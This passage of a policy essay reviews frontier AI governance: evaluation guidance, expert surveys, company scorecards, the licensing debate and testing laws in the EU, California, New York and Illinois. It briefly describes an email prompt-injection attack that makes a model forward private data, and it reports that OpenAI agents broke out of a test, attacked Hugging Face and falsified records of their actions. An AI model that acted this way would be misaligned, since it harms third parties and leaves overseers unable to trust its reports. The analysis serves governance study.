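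The guidance is much more specific about evaluation than the survey is. A developer would test earlier or similar models before training a new one, then test the new model at fixed checkpoints during training, extensively before deployment, and at regular intervals afterwards. Outside evaluators would get enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model, a version without safety mitigations, and related models of different sizes to study how its abilities grow with scale. They could also discuss their results, except where this would reveal proprietary information, cause substantial harm or distort competition. Three years later, evaluators were still negotiating with companies over several of these points.

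For capability thresholds, the guidance recommends that a company:

- decide in advance which risk assessment results would trigger action;
- express each threshold in specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it;
- set lower "buffer" thresholds, so that safeguards are in place before a model reaches the most worrying level;
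- commit to continuing only if stated safeguards are in place, and then reassess the risk that remains;
- tell the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment;
- prepare to pause training or reduce access if the safeguards are missing, for example by warning customers that this could happen.

The second recommendation is hard to meet. Anthropic's threshold for AI research fell short of it in 2026, when even METR couldn't tell whether the company had reached the threshold.

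The guidance warns that companies are unlikely to be able to define tests that "sufficiently reliably" detect all the risks they have identified. It advises them to consider other evidence as well, such as unexpected observations, expert forecasts and information from other companies. This advice was sound, and evaluation awareness and failures of elicitation have since strengthened the case for it. But it conflicts with the aim of having every observer reach the same answer, because people weigh forecasts and unexpected observations differently. The guidance leaves the company to resolve that conflict, although the company has an interest in launching its product.

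### What the government kept, dropped and added

The table compares practices in the survey with the nearest ones in the guidance.

| Practice in the survey | Mean rating | Nearest practice in the UK guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | Risk assessment before development and deployment, with continued monitoring | Kept |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | Tests before, during and after training, and after release | Kept, with more detail |
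| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | Independent evaluation with time, fine-tuning and a version without mitigations | Kept, with more detail |
| Pausing if a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.61 | Preparing to pause if a model reaches a threshold and agreed safeguards are missing | Narrowed |
| Security that eventually matches intelligence agencies' | 1.40 | Strong security in proportion to the risk | Weakened |
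| No open-sourcing of powerful models unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | Considering the risks of open-sourcing | Weakened |
| Registering large training runs with a state body | 1.06 | Giving the government details of the model, computing power and risks before training | Kept, with more detail |
| Treating internal deployment like external deployment | 0.97 | Adapting safeguards to each stage, including internal use | Partly kept |
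| Notifying a state body before deployment | 0.90 | Sharing details of the model and its risks with the government at deployment | Kept, with more detail |
| Letting other labs' researchers examine a model | 0.72 | None | Dropped |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.64 | None | Dropped |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | Sharing general risk information with other companies | Mostly dropped |
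| None | – | Thresholds set in advance and linked to safeguards | Added |
| None | – | Audits of training data | Added |
| None | – | Watermarks and other identifiers | Added |

The most important addition in the guidance is thresholds. The survey closed more than four months before Anthropic published the first policy built around them, and none of its 50 statements covered them. Thresholds are also why the grounds for pausing became narrower. In the survey, dangerous capabilities were enough reason to pause, whereas a company following the guidance can continue if it has the agreed safeguards. This is more practical, since a useful model may well have some dangerous capabilities, but safety then depends on whether the safeguards work.

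The government dropped most of the measures that would have made rivals inspect or warn one another, which were also among the least popular. It kept the ones that gave information to governments, which it has an obvious interest in receiving, although these measures had only moderate support. Lab staff rated notifying a state body before deployment at 0.5 and academics rated it at 1.5, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

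Critics thought the guidance asked for too little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) called most of the requests fine but said that some things were "glaringly missing, like independent risk assessments". The complaint is fair because, although the guidance asks for independent testing and for outside verification of a company's policy, the company still writes the risk assessment and decides what the test results mean.

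### A later survey with fewer company staff

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed a different group of experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The 76 respondents had expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination. They judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, then picked the ten they thought would work best together.

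Three measures did best on both counts. The ranges show agreement across the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 62–87% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents included third-party audits in the ten measures they chose from a list of 27. This is more informative than the 98% support for audits in the 2023 survey, because these respondents couldn't choose every measure. Only 7.9% of them worked in industry, compared with about half in the 2023 survey, so support for audits doesn't depend on lab staff.

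The two surveys are not fully independent. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both, and Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the 2023 survey, the UK guidance and the Shevlane paper. Only a quarter of the 303 people they approached took part. They also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions isolate the value of each measure but exclude most of the problems outside evaluators have had in practice. Some respondents raised those problems anyway, and warned that audits lacked standard methods and depended on the auditor's independence.

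### Scorecards of company practice

Within days of the guidance's publication, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with its 42 detailed practices. A group of 15 researchers gave two points for each practice a company met, one for each it might have met, and none for the rest. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. No company met the practice of preparing to withdraw a model rapidly after serious misuse. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, and the reviewers took this as a sign that the government had worded that practice too loosely.

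The assessors called the practices "best practice", a stronger term than the government's "menu". They scored what companies had written rather than what the companies did, so a low score could reflect a misunderstood question or a short answer. Anthropic, for example, lost points on training data apparently because it thought the government was asking about users' data.

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against a much stricter standard. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and included many practices that had strong support in the 2023 survey. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54%. This is the study's most useful figure, because it shows how much companies could improve by copying one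 another, without waiting for new science.

Some of the largest gaps concern practices that experts had supported in 2023. In the survey, 79% of those who answered wanted labs to have a chief risk officer, and 86% wanted an internal audit team that reports to the board. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described a role like chief risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. A company can adopt these practices without a breakthrough in testing, but it has to give somebody the standing to challenge its leaders.

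Like the 2023 review, this study rates written commitments. A company could do more than its framework promises, or less.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) also covers practice. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

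The top three companies each got a C+ for risk assessment, which includes dangerous capability tests and outside testing. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The 2023 survey named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as its examples of AGI labs, so its respondents' near-unanimous support for such tests is weak evidence of what developers in China or France would accept.

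The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

The index's overall grade combines indicators as different as watermarking, military use, and whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and each reviewer decides how to weight them. Two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had also answered the 2023 survey, so people from the same small field helped choose the practices and grade the companies on them.

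The reviewers gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026. About five weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of those tests and attacked Hugging Face. The six indicators for risk assessment cover how thoroughly a company tests its models and who checks the results, but none covers whether the company can contain a model during a test.

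## Licensing, standards and the dispute over frontier regulation

Companies can ignore a poor grade or a list of voluntary practices. Anderljung and colleagues argued in July 2023 that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models, and that governments would have to set and enforce rules. Critics replied that such rules would mainly hand control of AI to a few companies.

### Why rules about use would come too late

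Besides the danger that a model has capabilities nobody expected, Anderljung and colleagues describe a "deployment safety problem" and a "proliferation problem".

The deployment safety problem is that a developer can't reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also put instructions in the material a model reads. If a company lets a language model handle its email, for example, someone can send a message that looks harmless to a person but contains instructions to forward private data. Developers also have to guard against abilities they don't know the model has. Nearly every measure that blocks bad uses also hinders some good ones.

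The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread quickly once one company has developed them, because developers publish models, rivals reproduce them and thieves steal them. Besides the leak of Meta's LLaMA, the paper gives these examples:

- Nvidia described StyleGAN, which generates realistic photographs of faces, in December 2018 and published it two months later. By the end of 2019 people had discovered fake social media accounts that used its pictures.
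- DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020. Two years later another group published OpenFold, a similarly capable model that needed much less training data.
- In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate it, using answers from an OpenAI model.

Later research suggested that imitations like Stanford's don't match the larger model's abilities, which makes the example less convincing. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that their examples aren't necessarily typical, and that some of this spread is harmless or beneficial. But a thief can take a model before its developer releases it, and rules for hospitals or power companies don't help once that has happened. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to cover development as well as use.

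### Standards, information and enforcement

The proposal has three building blocks. First, companies, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Second, regulators would get information about what companies are building, through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. This information would be valuable to thieves too, so regulators should collect only what they need and show it to few people. Third, the paper describes increasingly strict measures to make companies comply.

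| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Voluntary certification | A company shows that it follows a standard, partly because customers may prefer companies that do |
| Public naming | The regulator announces violations, as financial regulators do with insider trading |
| Fines | The regulator makes violations expensive |
| Exclusion from the market | The regulator bars a company or its managers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from running listed companies |
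| Licence to deploy | A company needs permission before it releases a model widely |
| Licence to develop | A company needs permission before it trains a model |

A licence lets the regulator stop a company before it breaks a rule, whereas a fine punishes it afterwards. This difference matters most for extreme harm, because a company worth $20 billion can't pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, and raising the fine above what the company owns adds no deterrence.

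### Licences to deploy and to develop

To get a licence to deploy, a developer would have to show that it had met the safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. A licence to develop would come before anyone could test the finished model, so it would depend on the developer's preparations. The regulator might ask whether the developer can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses the risks before each training run.

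Governments less often require permission for research and development, but the paper gives two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate for testing and fly under restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. In both cases the research itself can endanger outsiders. The comparison with AI was fairly speculative in 2023, but it has seemed much stronger since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

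Carpenter (2024) examined whether a licensing system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration would suit frontier AI, and found several areas of weak fit. The product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain to be given reliable probabilities, and the risks may spread from one place to another. New tools can also make a model more capable after its release, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. And a regulator would often face the same problem companies face now, when tests neither demonstrate a dangerous capability nor rule one out.

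In the United States, licensing would also have to survive legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may cover some models or their outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. But the government would need to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

Anderljung and colleagues themselves had doubts about licensing, which they thought justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They thought it might be too burdensome for the models of 2023. They also thought premature rules could become fixed before anyone knew which ones worked, and could even slow safety research.

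They also worried about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. A regulator with too few experts is especially vulnerable because it has to rely on what companies tell it. They suggested precautions such as consulting independent experts, rotating officials between roles and making former officials wait before they work for companies they regulated. These precautions are sensible, but independent experts on frontier models were scarce in 2023.

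### Computing power as a first filter

The regulator has to know whether a model needs a licence before the company trains it, when there is no model to test. The company knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, and more computation tends to produce more capable models, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested planned computation as one possible filter.

Their example was a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Public estimates suggested that this was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model, and training at that scale would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. The figure was not based on a measurement of danger.

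A threshold like this is simple and objective, and only developers with a lot of money reach it, so they can probably afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting everyone below it, to spare universities and small companies. They also identified several weaknesses in the threshold.

A fixed computation threshold would become less effective as better algorithms get more out of the same computation. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and wouldn't need a licence. The paper suggests lowering the threshold by a formula based on new models' test results. This would keep dangerous models within the rules, but it would also bring in smaller developers each year, who are less able to afford compliance.

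Developers could also divide the training. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the threshold although neither company exceeded it alone. Anderljung and colleagues considered minimal requirements for publishing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. That would close part of the gap, but it would also regulate some of the developers they had wanted to exempt. A training threshold also doesn't count the computing power used when a model runs, which has become much more important since 2023.

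As an alternative, they considered regulating only models likely to be more capable than the best ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. This would track danger more closely, but the regulator would have to predict how a new algorithm or better data would affect a model's abilities. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can report it before training starts.

Defining the danger directly is no easier. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that turning a term such as "dangerous capabilities" into a workable rule involves value judgements and is sometimes not technically feasible. It favoured incident reports and third-party audits with government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically expanding their own capacity. Both would help under any system, but officials would receive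 incident reports only after something had gone wrong.

### Howard's objection about power

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that the proposal could cause a catastrophe of its own. His essay began as a deliberate search for faults in a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung had given him. Another of the paper's authors, Yonadav Shavit, even helped him strengthen his criticism. Howard's argument runs roughly as follows:

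1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm.
2. Developers can therefore satisfy a safety requirement only by keeping the full model private and offering the public a restricted service.
3. People with the full model can do far more than users of the service. In particular, they can use it to build better models faster.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those who own, steal or train such models could become more powerful than any state.

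Howard expects such a difference in power to lead to violence and subservience, as it has in the past. If AI never becomes that powerful, he thinks the rules are at worst unnecessary and may protect a few companies from competition.

Anderljung and colleagues had listed the centralisation of power among the risks of their proposal. They suggested giving governments the means to prevent abuses of market dominance and supporting wide access to beneficial, low-risk AI. These measures would help competition but wouldn't give the public access to the most powerful models. A better reply to Howard is that the gap in access exists even without regulation, since companies already keep some models for internal use, including the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face. With rules on development, governments could at least learn that such models exist and what they can do.

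Howard would regulate use instead. He wants people who misuse AI to be liable for the harm, and companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also recommends directly protecting dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. This last idea is compatible with frontier regulation. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

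The two sides disagree mainly about development. Howard holds that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. The break-ins of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because they happened while developers and their partners were testing models. If testing counts as use, then rules about use would have to apply inside AI companies, which is much of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

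### The case for open models

A rule that requires lasting control over a model would also restrict open models, whose files anyone can download. Howard begins his case for open models with the success of open-source software, which runs most of the web. He argues that most people aren't criminals, so society would be safer if defenders everywhere could study the best models and use them against threats. He cites a submission to the US government in which groups at Stanford and Princeton argued that open models promote transparency and innovation, distribute power, and make it easier for outside experts to find flaws.

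Anderljung and colleagues agree that open models can be an important public good and make academic research cheaper. They would delay publication only for models with potentially dangerous capabilities, until safe release was demonstrably feasible. Security researchers do something similar when they keep a software flaw secret until the company responsible has had time to fix it.

The analogy works fairly well for hacking, because a delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. It works less well for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program. Nobody can recall an open model after a mistake, and Howard himself points out that anyone can retrain one for new purposes. His case is persuasive for models that add little danger, but identifying those models requires testing.

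### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Some companies had called for licences before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes Sam Altman asking Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Narayanan and Kapoor opposed the idea in June 2023 in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They pointed out that malicious developers would train models without a licence, so a government would have to monitor the data centres where training takes place. As training became cheaper, it would have to monitor ever smaller users.

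Their evidence includes image recognition, where the cost of training a program to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 per year. If the cost of training frontier language models fell at the same rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million after a little over four years and $1 million after about eight and a half.

They also estimated that developers could train Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, for less than $1 million. This estimate depends on the price of computing. Training took 384 processors 60 days, which would cost about $0.8 million at the lowest hourly price they give and $2.3 million at the highest. Many organisations could still afford the higher figure, and bulk prices are generally lower.

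Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would gain "a few years" at most and make the industry more concentrated. If thousands of products used the same few models, one security flaw could affect all of them, and a job applicant rejected by one model might be rejected everywhere. A handful of companies would have great influence over what people could say and what they believed. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

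A delay of a few years could still be very valuable if governments used the time well. Anderljung and colleagues expected individual models to become less risky as society's defences improved. Licensing could therefore be worthwhile even if it only delayed the spread of a capability until hospitals had secured their computers or DNA synthesis companies had started screening orders.

The two parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument are also in tension, because a rule that nobody can enforce shouldn't concentrate the market much. Both can be true if universities and law-abiding companies obey the rule while criminals and foreign governments ignore it. That would be the worst outcome, and it becomes more likely as more organisations outside the regulator's reach learn to train powerful models.

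### Principles, rules and companies

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, asked how specific the requirements should be. A principle might require only that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, whereas a rule might require a company to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose.

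The chapter recommends starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely supervise how companies apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as knowledge improved. This approach would have avoided writing the tests of 2024 into law shortly before some became too easy for the best models.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. One is that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, but judging practices still takes a lot of expertise. A regulator would have had as much trouble as METR did deciding whether Anthropic had reached its AI research threshold, and might have had to defend its conclusion in court.

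The term "frontier AI" was also disputed. Schuett and colleagues cite Helfrich's article *The Harms of Terminology* (2024), subtitled as a call to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains that terms and metaphors can influence which policies governments pursue and how well laws work, and notes that "frontier AI" was central to the UK's 2023 summit. One reason to distrust the term is that it directs attention to the newest models and away from older systems that already do harm. Anderljung and colleagues had said, however, that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems too. Legislators can also avoid the term, since a computation threshold covers the same models whatever the law calls them.

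Governments can regulate the company instead of the model. Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote that one could license either the activity or the entity. Rules for companies suit problems that aren't specific to one model, such as poor security, weak internal oversight or careless testing. They also cover models that a company uses only internally, and make it less important to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

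California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, moved partly in this direction. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the law requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and still fall below the limit. Spending on AI research would be a better criterion for such a company, although accountants could dispute what counts as research. Regulating companies doesn't remove the need to test models, since even a well-run company has to find out what its models can do.

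### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed several times. In 2023 Altman wanted a licensing agency. OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and the company lobbied against SB 53. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on the approach of California and other states. In August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

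On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's case for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. He also wanted shared measures of progress towards AI systems that build more capable successors by themselves. These requests are close to the first two building blocks of 2023, but he didn't repeat Altman's call for a licensing agency.

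Critics again suspected self-interest. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules for California could create a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, telling the governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often couldn't.

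Lehane tried to answer this objection by limiting the national rules to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Most of the cost would then fall on OpenAI and its closest rivals, though a new company would still face it once it reached the frontier. The request for monitoring is also hard to dismiss as a way of hindering competitors. If such a rule had been in force in July, OpenAI would have broken it, because it wasn't running its monitoring software on the tests that led to the attack.

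Lehane's treatment of open models is less convincing. He doesn't want frontier safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name", and says most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. But he also expects open models to get closer to today's frontier. If the rules apply above a fixed level of capability, they will eventually cover open models. If they apply only to the most advanced models of the day, a dangerous open model could escape them once better models exist. Congress would have to choose between these options, and Lehane doesn't say in his post which one OpenAI prefers.

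The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that the proposal was close to the system the European Union had just agreed to scale back.

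## Testing duties in law

When OpenAI asked Congress for national rules in September 2026, European law had for over a year required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. California instead required large developers to publish how they assess their models and to follow what they published, but its law didn't specify which tests to run or which results would count as too dangerous.

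A careful company might behave the same way under either rule, but a careless one could satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing a weak policy. Most of the American laws require little more than disclosure.

| Measure | Who is covered | Must they test? | Must they disclose how they test? | Outside audit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers of very large "dual-use" models | No, but they had to report red-team results | To the government | No | October 2023 to January 2025 |
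| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Yes | They must document their tests | Not in the article itself | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Only as their own frameworks promise | To the public | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | To the public, "in detail" | No | January 2027 |
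| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | To the public | Yearly, of compliance | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | No | No | Optional | January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Companies that volunteer | No, but the government may test | No | No | June 2026 |

### The first American reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. According to a summary by the law firm Brownstein, companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

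Until the department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anderljung and colleagues had used the same figure as an example three months earlier.

The order gave the government information, the second building block of their proposal, but attached no automatic consequence to a bad test result. A president could also revoke it, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

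### The European duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. A company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (attacking the model to find faults). The company must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Systemic risk is much broader than extreme risk in the Shevlane paper, since it includes harm to fundamental rights and has no minimum number of deaths.

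The article doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities to test for. The safety chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice contains more detailed instructions for companies. Companies that sign it also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

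The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them.

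The Act covers models that companies place on the European market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company may therefore be able to keep a dangerous research model outside the Act, at least for a time. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research model of this type.

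### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried an approach much closer to licensing. An early draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certification reports and publish its findings. The final bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. His objection reflects an older dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses.

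Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

The new bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. An earlier version required annual outside audits from 2030. According to the committee's earlier analysis, that date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. A legislative analysis of the changes shows that late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential.

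The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, which should make it harder to avoid the threshold by dividing the training between companies.

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

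- publish a framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and manage the risks of internal use;
- comply with that framework;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments and results no later than the release of a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

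Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Shevlane and colleagues set their threshold hundreds of times higher. Legislators therefore adopted the concern about catastrophe but set the threshold much closer to the scale of ordinary industrial disasters.

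The definition excludes information already available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a version of Anderljung and colleagues' counterfactual standard, worded so that a company can't use earlier foundation models as the baseline.

### What follows a bad result in California

The hypothetical model Heron scored 58% on a virology test after further training. If its maker were a large frontier developer, SB 53 would require the company to summarise its risk assessments and their results when it released Heron, but no score would make the release illegal.

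If the company's framework promised not to release any model that scored above 50% after further training, releasing Heron would break the law. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". If the framework promised only to take such scores into account, the same release would be legal.

The company could also change its promise. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. This makes it harder for a company to weaken its promise quietly, but the company can still do so publicly. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause almost two months after the law took effect.

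The reporting rules also have gaps. The law defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Two, theft of model weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't appear to meet any of the four definitions.

The last definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in tests designed to produce deception. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their actions, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so a prosecutor could argue that the definition applied. OpenAI could answer that the behaviour didn't demonstrate enough additional risk. A law about catastrophic AI risk should make clear whether a developer has to report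 hundreds of its agents breaking into another company.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well the reporting system works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027.

### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also reports pressure from the technology industry.

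The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed the earlier text, replaced most of it with California's, and removed the ban on release. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements, so it could close some of the gaps without a new law.

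A large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act doesn't make filing depend on a safety review. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

Illinois requires the audits that California had removed. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

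The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one Pritzker signed, requires an auditor with access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

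These conditions address several of the complaints that evaluators made while negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI. The rule on financial interests might be a problem for Faculty, because its owner has ties to Anthropic.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties, including its own framework, and whether its internal controls work, but doesn't have to test a model. Mökander and colleagues would call this a governance audit. It could reveal that a company skipped a promised test, which outsiders can seldom discover themselves, but a company that promised very little could pass easily.

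Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all of them. Illinois could have the largest effect, since no company is likely to build separate safety procedures for one state.

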